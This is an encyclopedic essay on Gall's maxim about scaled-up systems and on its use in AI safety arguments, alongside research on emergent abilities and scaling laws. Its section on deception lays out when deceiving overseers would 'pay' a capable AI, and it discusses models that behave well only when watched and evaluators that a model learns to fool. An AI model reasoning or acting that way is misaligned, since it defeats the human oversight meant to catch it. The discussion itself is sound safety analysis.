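# Gall's maxim that a scaled-up system does not behave like the smaller one, and its use in arguments about AI

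## Where the maxim comes from and what kind of statement it is

Gall's maxim is an adage from *Systemantics* (Gall, 1977): "A large system, produced by expanding the dimensions of a smaller system ..." John Gall (1925–2014) was an American pediatrician, and *Systemantics* is a comic treatise on why organizations and machines so often fail to do what their builders intended. He meant his laws to cover almost anything with parts that serve some purpose, such as a post office, a steamship, or a shipbuilding company. AI safety writers have since used the maxim to argue that larger AI models will not behave like smaller ones.

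### The pediatrician and the book

Gall trained in pediatrics at the Mayo Clinic, practised in Ann Arbor, Michigan, for some forty years and taught at the University of Michigan, with systems as a sideline. In the preface, he traces the book to the misfortune of a colleague, "Jones", who studied intellectual disability at a small state institution where the administrators left him alone. Jones then joined a large, well-funded federal project. Within three months his own research had stopped, and the same had happened to a dozen other professionals on the staff. The two men considered comic explanations popular at the time, such as the Peter Principle, which says that people rise until they reach a job they cannot do. It did not fit, because the project was new and nobody had risen far. Gall decided that the problem was systems themselves.

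After thirty publishers turned down his manuscript, Gall published it himself in 1975 as *General Systemantics*. Some academic journals reviewed it, and the New York Times printed a condensed version in December 1976. The newspaper's book company, Quadrangle, published the trade edition the following year. Gall nearly doubled the book's length for the second edition in 1986 and retitled the third edition *The Systems Bible* in 2002.

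### How Gall reaches the maxim

The maxim closes the third chapter, "The Mysterious Ways of Systems". The chapter begins with the old complaint that things do not work very well, which Gall sharpens by observing that they go wrong in paradoxical ways. The Aswan Dam trapped the silt that used to fertilize Egyptian fields, so Egypt built fertilizer plants, and the plants used so much electricity that the dam had to run at capacity to supply them. From cases like this Gall concludes that complex systems behave in ways nobody expected, which he calls the Generalized Uncertainty Principle. Complex systems here are systems of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to work out from the individual parts. The reason he gives is that a designer may know all the implications of a system that exists only in the designer's head, but hardware and people belong to the real world, and nobody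 knows everything about that.

He then turns to "Climax Design", his term for building the largest and most complex examples of a kind, where he thinks the uncertainty principle shows most clearly. He describes three such constructions and "formalizes" his observations as the maxim, which he gives two mock-formal names, the Non-Additivity Theorem and the Climax Design Theorem.

An appendix lists the maxim as a corollary of the uncertainty principle, but the maxim doesn't follow from that principle. A system could surprise its designers equally at every size, or it could change with size in a way that an engineer works out beforehand. The chapter conflates the question of whether a large system differs from a small one with the question of whether anyone could have foreseen the difference.

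### The three cases

The first case is the building at Cape Kennedy in Florida where NASA assembled its Moon rockets. Gall calls it the largest building in the world and wrongly reports that it makes its own clouds and rain, so that the rockets it was meant to shelter are exposed to storms inside it. Herridge, in *Kennedy at 60*, an anniversary article for NASA, dismisses the indoor rain, clouds and fog as myths and traces the stories to the years of construction.

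NASA has also measured the air inside. For *VAB Temperature and Humidity Study*, Lane, Youngquist and colleagues (2014) placed 17 sensors around the building, logged temperature and humidity every ten minutes for a year, and compared the temperatures with readings from three wind towers outside. The building delayed and reduced the swings in outdoor temperature, usually more so at the higher levels. That may well be an effect of size, since a larger building has less wall for each cubic metre of air and should follow the weather more slowly. If so, the building does behave differently from a smaller shed, but in the opposite direction from the one Gall described, and its steadier temperatures confirm the maxim just as an indoor storm would have.

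The boiler failure on the liner *Queen Elizabeth 2* did happen. The ship had three sets of boilers for safety, and Gall recounts that all three failed at once on a cruise in fine weather. He gives no date, but he seems to mean the breakdown of spring 1974. Time magazine reported that a leaking fuel line had put out all three boilers little more than a day from New York. The Reuters news film *ATLANTIC OCEAN* (1974) shows lifeboats ferrying the passengers to a Norwegian liner southwest of Bermuda on 3 April.

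The ship is a poor example of expansion, though, because it was smaller than the liner whose name it inherited. The old *Queen Elizabeth* measured about 83,700 gross tons and had twelve boilers. The new ship measured about 65,900 and had three, since its owners wanted a ship that was cheaper to run and could enter more ports. Its redundancy failed because a single leak disabled all three boilers. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can also happen on a small vessel, such as a fishing boat with two engines and one fuel tank.

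The third case, the Bell telephone network, did grow out of smaller networks. Gall describes callers who pick up the receiver and overhear a transatlantic conversation, and calls to the house next door that are routed through California. He gives no fault counts and does not compare Bell with a smaller telephone company. He attributes the problems partly to new computers that search for the least congested circuits, which are a change in design as much as in size. So one of the three cases is a myth, one concerns a ship that its owners had scaled down, and the third may be right but is supported only by anecdotes.

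Gall has better material elsewhere in the book. He grants that garbage collection in a small or medium-sized town removes some of the garbage. He then imagines a school of theorists who point to large cities, where strikes and mountains of garbage leave people worse off because they had come to rely on the service. This at least compares one service at two sizes. He also repeats, without a source, a finding from early computing that the probability of a malfunction rose with the fourth power of the number of vacuum tubes. Doubling the tubes would multiply the probability by sixteen.

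His own favourite is the supertanker, which receives a mock award as the year's best example of the maxim. He sets aside the faults that come from plain greed, such as fitting a single boiler and a single propeller. The award is for supertankers' tendency to explode when they are sailing home empty. The cause may be electrical discharges in the oil-soaked air of the cavernous hold, though Gall says it "is not well understood". Shipbuilders had enlarged a familiar design, and the suspected cause involves the space this created.

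### An adage with the trappings of a theorem

Librarians catalogued the 1977 edition under system theory, with the subheading "Anecdotes, facetiae, satire, etc." The word "theorem" is part of the joke, since a mathematical theorem comes with a proof and Gall proves nothing. He says in his glossary that observation bogs down in data and experiments distort the systems they touch, so one should instead think very clearly and write down the result. He expects readers to dispute the propositions and to throw some of them out as "trivial, erroneous, or incomprehensible", and he includes a tear-out sheet for sending in their own. He seriously hopes the book will help people avoid some of the worse mistakes of the past, but he never claims to have tested anything in it.

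Early readers took the book in that spirit and did not single out the maxim. A magazine review, Reason's *Systemantics* (1978), placed Gall alongside Murphy, Parkinson and Peter for his advice to leave a working system alone, which it treated as a new law. Judge (1980), in *Why Systems Fail and Problems Sprout Anew*, went through the numbered axioms half-seriously and matched them to the habits of international organizations. Judge discusses the United Nations' interest in UFOs under the axiom on unpredictable behaviour, but does not mention the maxim.

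Gall's maxim is hard to prove false because he does not specify which behaviour changes, at what size, or whether the change is for better or worse. If he means only that something will differ, he can hardly be wrong, because two systems of different sizes always differ in something, if only in cost. The maxim is false if it means that every behaviour of interest changes, because two kilograms of iron melt at the same temperature as one. Most people who quote it presumably mean that some behaviour they care about will change enough to matter. That claim is worth making, but it needs a reason why this behaviour should depend on size, which the maxim does not provide.

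### Cases with a mechanism

The best-known such reason is now called the square-cube law, which Galileo set out in *Two New Sciences* (1638). If a builder doubles every length of a column that has to hold up its own weight, its cross-sectional area grows fourfold but its volume and weight grow eightfold, so each square centimetre of the base carries twice the load. More generally, if every length grows by a factor *k*, the area grows by *k*² and the weight by *k*³, so the stress (the load per unit of area) grows by *k*³/*k*² = *k*. If the material fails at five times the stress in the original column, a builder can increase every length almost fivefold but no further.

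The biologist J. B. S. Haldane applied the same arithmetic to giants in his essay "On Being the Right Size" (1926). A giant ten times as tall, wide and thick as a man weighs a thousand times as much, but his bones have only a hundred times the cross-section, so every square inch of bone has to bear ten times the load. Haldane noted that a human thigh bone breaks under about ten times a man's weight, and concluded that such giants would break their thighs at every step. Large land animals such as elephants avoid this because their legs are thicker in proportion to their height than those of smaller animals such as gazelles.

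The maxim holds for the column and the giant, and the square-cube law adds details that Gall left out. Stress in the supports increases with size, and the limit depends on the strength of the material. An engineer who has seen only the small column can calculate how much the large one will differ, using only measurements of the small one.

Philip Anderson's 1972 essay in *Science*, "More Is Different", makes a case closer to Gall's talk of surprise. Anderson, a physicist, accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that anyone could reconstruct the rest of science from them, because new properties appear at each level of complexity and scientists need new laws and concepts to describe them. One of his examples is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen flips from one side of the hydrogens to the other some thirty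 billion times a second, so the molecule favours neither side, in keeping with the symmetry of the underlying laws. A much larger molecule, such as a sugar, practically never flips like this. It stays left-handed or right-handed even though the laws favour neither, and a chemist has to find out which by observation.

Physicists call this symmetry breaking, and it gives Anderson a mechanism by which adding parts changes the kind of behaviour, which Gall lacks. It also makes Anderson's claim narrower, because he was writing about the passage from a few particles to very many, and from one science to the next. That gives no reason to expect anything new between one kilogram of iron and two. Gall does not list the essay in his bibliography, and nothing in his chapter depends on it.

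### Gall's law is a different claim

Readers who know Gall from software engineering usually know him for another sentence, from the seventh chapter: "A complex system that works is invariably found to have evolved from a simple ..." He adds that nobody can make a complex system work by designing it from scratch. Gall gave the statement no title, but others named it Gall's law. Ken Orr in 1981, Grady Booch in 1991 and others quoted it in books on software design as advice to start small.

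Gall's law is about how working systems came to be, while the maxim is about how a system's behaviour changes when it grows. Either could be true without the other. A program might grow step by step from a simple version, in line with Gall's law, and still behave the same at every size, contrary to the maxim. The law also refers to systems that have evolved, which usually means they have gained new parts and lost old ones, whereas the maxim refers to expanding the dimensions of what is already there. Gall admits that he does not know how a working simple system turns into a working complex one, so the law does not help predict what the larger system will do.

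### What it means to scale a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to reduce the loss, the average error of the predictions. Scaling means increasing the model's parameters, training data or computing power. Developers usually increase all three together, and the computation grows fastest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the computation. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion on broadly the same design. To make GPT-3, OpenAI's engineers laid out a wider and deeper network, set its parameters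 to random values and trained it from the beginning on more text, so it kept none of the parameter values that training had found for GPT-2.

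## The argument that larger AI models will not behave like smaller ones

In May 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied Gall's maxim to models like GPT-3 in "Complex Systems for AI Safety", the third post in the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. Hendrycks was then a doctoral student in machine learning at Berkeley. The essay quotes the maxim in full alongside other lessons about complex systems, most of them from Gall, and notes what each one implies for AI.

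They argue from the maxim that people should expect a larger system to have new qualities, including abilities that smaller versions lacked altogether, as well as being better at what it already did. Their example is deception, which may be a poor strategy for a weak system but a better one for a capable system, so a system's conduct can change as its abilities grow. They conclude that scaling up an aligned system and expecting it to stay fully aligned "is not an airtight idea", and that developers should take care when scaling even a highly reliable system.

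That conclusion is modest. To deny a guarantee, Hendrycks and Woodside only have to show that failure is possible, and they do not say how likely it is. A later summary on the Effective Altruism Forum made the much stronger claim that proposals to align small models first and then scale them up are misleading. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend something close to those proposals a few lines after their original claim.

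### Why they call a neural network a complex system

Hendrycks and Woodside define a complex system in the usual way, as one that cannot be explained by studying its parts separately. Power grids, insect colonies, brains and financial markets all fit this definition. They add that such systems are too organized for many statistical methods, which assume that the parts vary independently.

They give several reasons for adding neural networks to the list. A network spreads each concept redundantly over many units, which influence one another through many weak, nonlinear connections. Nobody writes its contents by hand, and its internal organization forms as training reduces the loss. Some models can adapt to a new task from a few examples. Models also follow scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict loss from size, data or computing power, and they acquire capabilities nobody planned.

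The last two reasons are in tension, though they don't contradict each other. If developers can predict a large model's loss from small ones, then in that respect the large system does behave like the small one. But loss is an average over a vast number of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even when a particular ability appears only in larger models. Calling a network complex therefore doesn't establish which of its behaviours will change with size.

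Their definition also differs from the maxim in that it concerns the step from parts to a whole, whereas the maxim concerns the step from a small whole to a large one. A researcher who cannot explain a network's behavior from its units might still predict a larger network's behavior from a series of smaller ones, as researchers do for loss with scaling laws. So the first step of the argument needs evidence from models of different sizes. *AISN 44*, an issue of the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, gives the usual examples: small language models that produce coherent sentences may suddenly become able to translate or do three-digit arithmetic when developers scale them up.

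### When deception starts to pay

The essay has one sentence on deception. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, says more about why it might appear. An AI system could deceive people without being malicious. If its goal is human approval, it may win approval more efficiently by tricking people than by doing good work, and smarter agents are better at tricking people. The paper compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only when someone was monitoring them.

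A little arithmetic, which is not in either text, makes the argument more exact. Suppose that honest work is worth *h* to the system, that successful deception is worth *d*, and that getting caught costs *c*. If deception succeeds with probability *p*, it pays when

*pd* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *h*, which is the same as *p* > (*h* + *c*)/(*d* + *c*).

With *h* = 1, *d* = 3 and *c* = 5, the threshold is three quarters. A system that would get away with deception half the time does better by staying honest, and one that would get away with it four times in five does better by deceiving. A gradual increase in skill can therefore cause an abrupt switch from honesty to deception, even if nothing else about the system changes. The square-cube law provides this kind of mechanism for columns, but Gall did not provide one for his maxim.

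The same inequality shows that the argument assumes the system already had goals its developers did not intend. If successful deception is worth no more to the system than honest work, the threshold is at least 1, and no amount of skill will make deception worthwhile. A system whose only goals are those its developers intend therefore has no reason to become deceptive just because it has become more capable. A system that does become deceptive had other goals all along and behaved well because it would have been caught. It was never aligned, although it passed every test of alignment when it was small. The main question is whether developers can tell these two systems apart while they are still small, and the maxim does not help answer it.

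Sustained deception also requires a fairly steady aim. Researchers on Anthropic's alignment blog have suggested that more intelligent models may instead fail through incoherence, undermining their own efforts and pursuing no consistent objective. They build on a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, in which people judged smarter entities, from animals to organizations, to be less coherent. The survey collected impressions rather than measuring behavior, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better at scheming.

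A change with size can also be for the better. Hendrycks and Mazeika grant that a more intelligent model could avoid failures more easily as well as cause more harm. In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 base models, which have had only the initial training on text. Below roughly 3.5 billion parameters, models that reasoned better tended to be less truthful, but above that size reasoning and truthfulness improved together. The turning point also depended on the model's design and training data, so size was only part of the explanation.

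### Which lines of Gall these writers use

Hendrycks cited Gall before he used the maxim. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, quotes a different line from Gall, "intrasystem goals come first", meaning that the parts of a system develop goals of their own and put them ahead of the system's purpose. The paper applies this to AI systems that break an objective into smaller goals and then pursue those at the objective's expense. A separate passage on hazardous abilities that emerge with scale mentions GPT-3's arithmetic but not Gall.

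Hendrycks and Mazeika cite *The Systems Bible* for the same point about internal goals, with the example of a bureaucratic department that captures power and diverts a company from its original goals. In an appendix they quote Gall's law and the line that "the crucial variables are discovered by accident". They use both to argue against researchers who try to design a perfectly safe AI in theory before anyone has built it. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not quote the maxim.

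Steinhardt, who supervised Hendrycks's doctorate, argues in "Complex Systems are Hard to Control" (2023) that deep networks resemble ecosystems and markets, which tend to respond to control in unintended ways. New highways, for example, attract new drivers and can leave a city more congested than before. He traces the difficulty to feedback loops and emergence, and for emergence he invokes "More is Different", the title of Anderson's essay. He adapts Gall's law and cites other chapters of Gall on the goals that systems develop and their tendency to encroach on their surroundings, but he doesn't use the maxim either.

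The idea later appeared in a textbook, Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Its chapter *Complex Systems* lists *The Systems Bible* among five works for further reading. One review question in the chapter's section *Complex Systems for AI Safety* is whether people can build large working systems by scaling up small ones. The model answer, which restates the maxim without Gall's wording, is that unexpected behaviours can "switch on" as a system grows, so a safe small system does not guarantee a safe large one.

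Few other sources apply Gall's maxim to AI. Kay's *SERI MATS* summarizes the 2022 essay as an exercise for Hendrycks's stream of that training programme for AI safety researchers. Most of the people who cite Gall about AI are Hendrycks's co-authors, his supervisor or his students, so their agreement provides little independent support. Systems thinking about AI is more widespread, but it draws on other sources. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, begins from the lesson that safety is a property of a whole system. It shares its title with a book by Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in high-risk industries and whose work Hendrycks and Woodside also use.

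### Gall's law and scaling in small steps

Hendrycks and Woodside quote Gall's law shortly after the maxim and conclude from it that making today's simpler systems safe and then carefully scaling them is more likely to succeed than building an aligned complex system from scratch. This seems to conflict with the maxim, because if large systems don't behave like small ones, it is unclear why work on the small ones should help.

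They respond briefly that systems do behave differently when scaled, but that the ones that work still evolved from smaller ones, and that someone who cannot align the simple version is unlikely to align the complex one. On this view, success with the small system is nearly necessary but not sufficient, so the two statements can both be true. The textbook's model answer is likewise that scaling up a safe system is the better bet, provided it is done cautiously.

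I think the harder problem is that Gall's law is about systems that *work*, while Steinhardt's version says that a large *safe* system often evolves from a small safe one.

 Gall's own supertankers show the difference. They descended from smaller tankers that worked, and some of them exploded.

The law also fits awkwardly with how developers make models. They trained GPT-3 from scratch, so it did not evolve from GPT-2 the way a program grows out of its earlier versions. Only the design, the training method and the engineers' knowledge evolved. On this reading, Gall's law favours testing an alignment method on small models and revising it before using it on large ones. Steinhardt instead applies the law within the training of a single model. He doubts that fine-tuning, the later and narrower stage of training, can repair a model that is misaligned after its initial training, so he wants developers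 to keep it aligned throughout.

Neither the maxim nor Gall's law alone implies that AI models should be scaled in small steps with new tests at each, though together they might seem to recommend it. The maxim does not rule out a change in behaviour between two models of nearly the same size, and the law does not mention tests. Hendrycks and Woodside base the need for testing on another of Gall's lines, that nobody can ordinarily predict from a complex system's structure how it will fail.

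The case for small steps depends almost entirely on testing the model after each one. GPT-3 has about seven doublings more parameters than GPT-2. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment has a 10% chance of failing somewhere along the way. Dividing the increase into seven steps doesn't change that chance. But if tests catch nine failures in ten and the developers stop when they find one, the chance of continuing with a misaligned model falls to 1%. A single test after one big jump might catch just as many failures, but tests between small steps would catch them earlier, when the model can presumably do less damage and the developers have fewer changes to search through.

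This approach can fail with deception, because a model that behaves well only when observed will pass the tests. Kay complains that the essay praises learning by tinkering but does not explain how it would work on a deceptive model. A commenter on the essay adds that iteration doesn't help if the first serious failure is fatal. Steinhardt fears that a model trained first under error-prone evaluators and then under slightly better ones could learn to fool each in turn, much as low doses of antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. He would start with high-quality oversight. Small steps are therefore sensible if the tests are strong from the beginning, but weak tests that improve along with the model could make matters worse.

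Any such programme also assumes that something carries over from small models to large ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge this in a worked example on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model to be set off by a secret trigger. They treat trojans as a small-scale version of an AI that turns against its operators, and admit that the research could be irrelevant if hidden behaviour in advanced systems is very different from trojans. They still see some chance that it will transfer, partly because deep learning has proved a durable approach.

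### Objections to the analogy

Gall drew his maxim from offices, ships and telephone networks. A reader of the 2022 essay also asked why lessons about systems that humans build for humans should hold for an intelligence above the human level. The mechanism by which growth changes a system's behavior may well differ between the two. A growing company adds managers and departments with interests of their own, while a larger neural network has more units of the same kind, all adjusted by one training process.

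Steinhardt considers a version of this objection, that neurons are not agents as the members of a firm are. He replies that groups of neurons might come to act as agents, and compares them to the compulsions in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which persist against the patient's wishes. He also points out that a deployed model interacts with users and other software, which adapt to it. The first reply supports the original analogy with another analogy. The second is sound but has little to do with size, because a small model with a hundred million users would be part of the same feedback loops. Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet commonplace in deep networks.

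A reader of Steinhardt's essay made a different complaint, that the argument is partly circular. If "complex" means hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this problem because it mentions only interacting components that adapt to their environment. But the first hallmark he gives is behaviour that one cannot easily reduce to behaviour at smaller scales, which brings the problem back. The field's vocabulary doesn't help resolve this. *On Complexity Science* includes the complaint that its author never gets a simple explanation of the subject, and David Krakauer, a leading figure in the field, does not count hurricanes as complex systems because they do not encode the world around them.

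The argument could avoid this circularity by defining complexity as something countable, such as the number of connections, and then testing whether systems with more of it are harder to control. Steinhardt instead gives examples that GPT-4 produced for him. The same reader objected that most of these examples describe a single attempt at control, whereas people who try repeatedly can learn from the results. In a comment on the 2022 essay, someone else noted that epidemiologists use statistics and repeated calculation to make useful predictions about nonlinear systems.

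Hendrycks and Woodside hold that the study of complex systems predicts as well as explains, and Kay was impressed that Gall seemed to have anticipated AI models with goals of their own. But AI researchers had described that possibility in 2019, and GPT-3's arithmetic was also known before the essay matched either to a line from Gall. His book has dozens of axioms, and a reader who already knows what happened can choose the ones that fit. A real prediction would name an ability or behavior, and the model size at which it should appear, before anyone had trained the model. The maxim is still a good reason to test a model again after enlarging it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite studies of actual models, and don't mention Gall, when they warn that new abilities can emerge that designers didn't anticipate.

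## Whether a larger model's abilities can be predicted from smaller ones

The best evidence against the maxim is that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, along a curve that researchers can work out from small models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that store the vocabulary. When the models had enough text to learn from, their loss *L* followed a power law in the number of parameters *N*:

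*L* = (*K*/*N*)⁰·⁰⁷⁶, where *K* is a constant.

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶ ≈ 0.84, a drop of about 16%. Increasing it ten-thousandfold roughly halves the loss. The arrangement of the parameters hardly mattered. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly large one with 48 narrower layers.

The square-cube law follows from geometry, but Kaplan and colleagues fitted their exponent to measurements, so it is not guaranteed to hold far outside the measured range. They note that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, adds a floor for the loss to the formula and treats any such law as a local empirical model, because the slope varies between experimental set-ups.

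Companies could still rely on the curve for planning. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was close to the prediction.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored lower than expected. Forecasting these scores is more impressive than forecasting loss, since people care about whether a model can write a working program. But the method only works for problems that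 the small models solve at least occasionally, and a new ability would show up on problems they never solve.

The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

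### Abilities that appeared suddenly

The argument that a larger model's abilities cannot be predicted from smaller ones rests mostly on results like those collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and adds that nobody would have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. As model size increases, scores for such an ability stay at the level of guessing and then rise well above it. In a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

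The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers had seen no progress across a range of model sizes, so they reasonably suspected the network's design or training objective, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. They turned out to be wrong, because Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

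In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that average performance improves smoothly with scale, while performance on particular tasks can jump abruptly. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. They compared this to weather, which varies much more from day to day than seasonal averages do.

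A model's average score can rise smoothly with size even if each ability appears abruptly. Suppose there are a thousand abilities, each of which switches on all at once at a certain model size, and these sizes are spread evenly over the range. The average score then rises in a nearly straight line. A developer who had only the average could predict it very well but would not know which ability came next.

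However, the size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain this. Following instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. So a jump in one family of models shows that size mattered within that family, but it is weak evidence of the size another family will need.

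### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. For example, a ten-token answer might earn a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

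| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The first column rises steadily, and so does the quality of the answers when measured by the number of wrong tokens. In the last column, the ability seems to appear suddenly. On a test of only a hundred questions, the first model would probably score zero, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

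The same arithmetic makes the addition results look much less abrupt. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The last step is still large, but the model also grew more than thirteenfold between the second and third scores, and there was no GPT-3 model of intermediate size, so we can't tell how steep the rise was.

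Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence than the experiments, because both metrics are so common that many of the jumps would be expected to appear under them anyway.

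The researchers also produced such jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell gradually as the networks grew. When they counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a chosen threshold, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The paper makes a weaker claim, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some earlier reports of them appear to be mirages.

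### What the change of metric leaves unexplained

Users often need the whole answer to be right. A phone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, and a program with one wrong character may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it scores well on the gentler metric, but it is off by 7,000. If users need exact answers, the jump in the strict score is a real change in what they can do with the model, even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

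This doesn't defeat the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, because a jump that matters can still be predictable. A developer who knows that per-token accuracy is rising from 0.8 to 0.95 can calculate that the strict score will rise from 11% to 60%. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval used the logarithm of the pass rate for a similar reason. The logarithm of *p*¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of *p*, so progress invisible in the raw score becomes measurable. The calculation is possible only if someone thought of the task beforehand and measured the small models finely enough.

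Some jumps also appear when performance is measured continuously. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose. The pattern remained when they measured the probability the model gave the right answer, a continuous measure. The threshold was at about the same loss for all three sizes, so size seems to have improved scores on these tests mainly by lowering the loss. A developer can use such a threshold to forecast the next model's performance, but only after an earlier model has crossed it.

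Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps in BIG-Bench. The method divides the total rise in the score by the typical step between neighbouring models, and counts a jump only if the result exceeds 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump.

The survey also reports contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who examined two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models on twelve benchmarks in all and found gradual, uneven curves instead of sharp transitions. Their finding is a useful corrective to a literature based on a few famous models. But pooling model families whose abilities jump at different sizes will produce a gradual curve even when each family jumps sharply, so the result does not rule out jumps within a family.

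### Two runs of the same model can differ

Most graphs of ability against size use one trained model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the size where an ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned the task and one that had mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose smoothly with size. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the strict score with a continuous measure of error.

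If the chance that a model acquires an ability rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size will often see a sudden jump, and will sometimes see the ability appear and then vanish in a larger model. Better metrics cannot remove this limit on forecasting, because even someone who knew these chances exactly could tell a developer only that the next model had, say, an 80% chance of acquiring the ability. Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters after retraining parts of them on exam questions, but nobody has repeated the largest training runs often enough to check whether their results vary in the same way.

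### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. They write that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganized so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour. An engineer can use water's pressure and density to predict how it flows without tracking its molecules, and this would hold even if the change from a few molecules to many were gradual. A jump in a test score is therefore neither necessary for emergence nor enough to establish it.

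They require stronger evidence of emergence in language models than in water. Water molecules are simple and alike, so any order in the fluid comes from their interaction. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually to fit a vast amount of human text, and much of the order in the trained model was already in that text. To show that an ability is emergent, a researcher would have to find a compact mechanism inside the network that explains it. Berti and colleagues point out that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued have not been tested by this standard.

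The stricter meaning is closer to Anderson's "More Is Different" than Wei and colleagues' usage is, though they cite his essay. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust tests on a small model, which requires knowing whether the large model will do something the small one did not. A new ability can cause trouble whether or not it has a compact mechanism.

### How often forecasts of task scores work

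Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data to see how often a simple trend connects a model's loss to its score on a task. After the usual mathematical transformation, the scores stayed close to a straight line in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. The other 61% might still be predictable with a different curve, but a developer would have to know which curve before seeing the large model.

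A model's average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on individual tasks. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues could predict a model's average error from its loss, but they left predicting individual tasks to later work. This is the pattern Ganguli and colleagues described, and it matters for safety because a dangerous ability is an ability to do a particular task.

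A larger model's abilities are also easier to predict when the training data stays fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small models, cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked ability across changes in size and design as long as the data stayed the same. Developers who improve their data between generations therefore lose some predictability. The review also concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in task scores without eliminating it.

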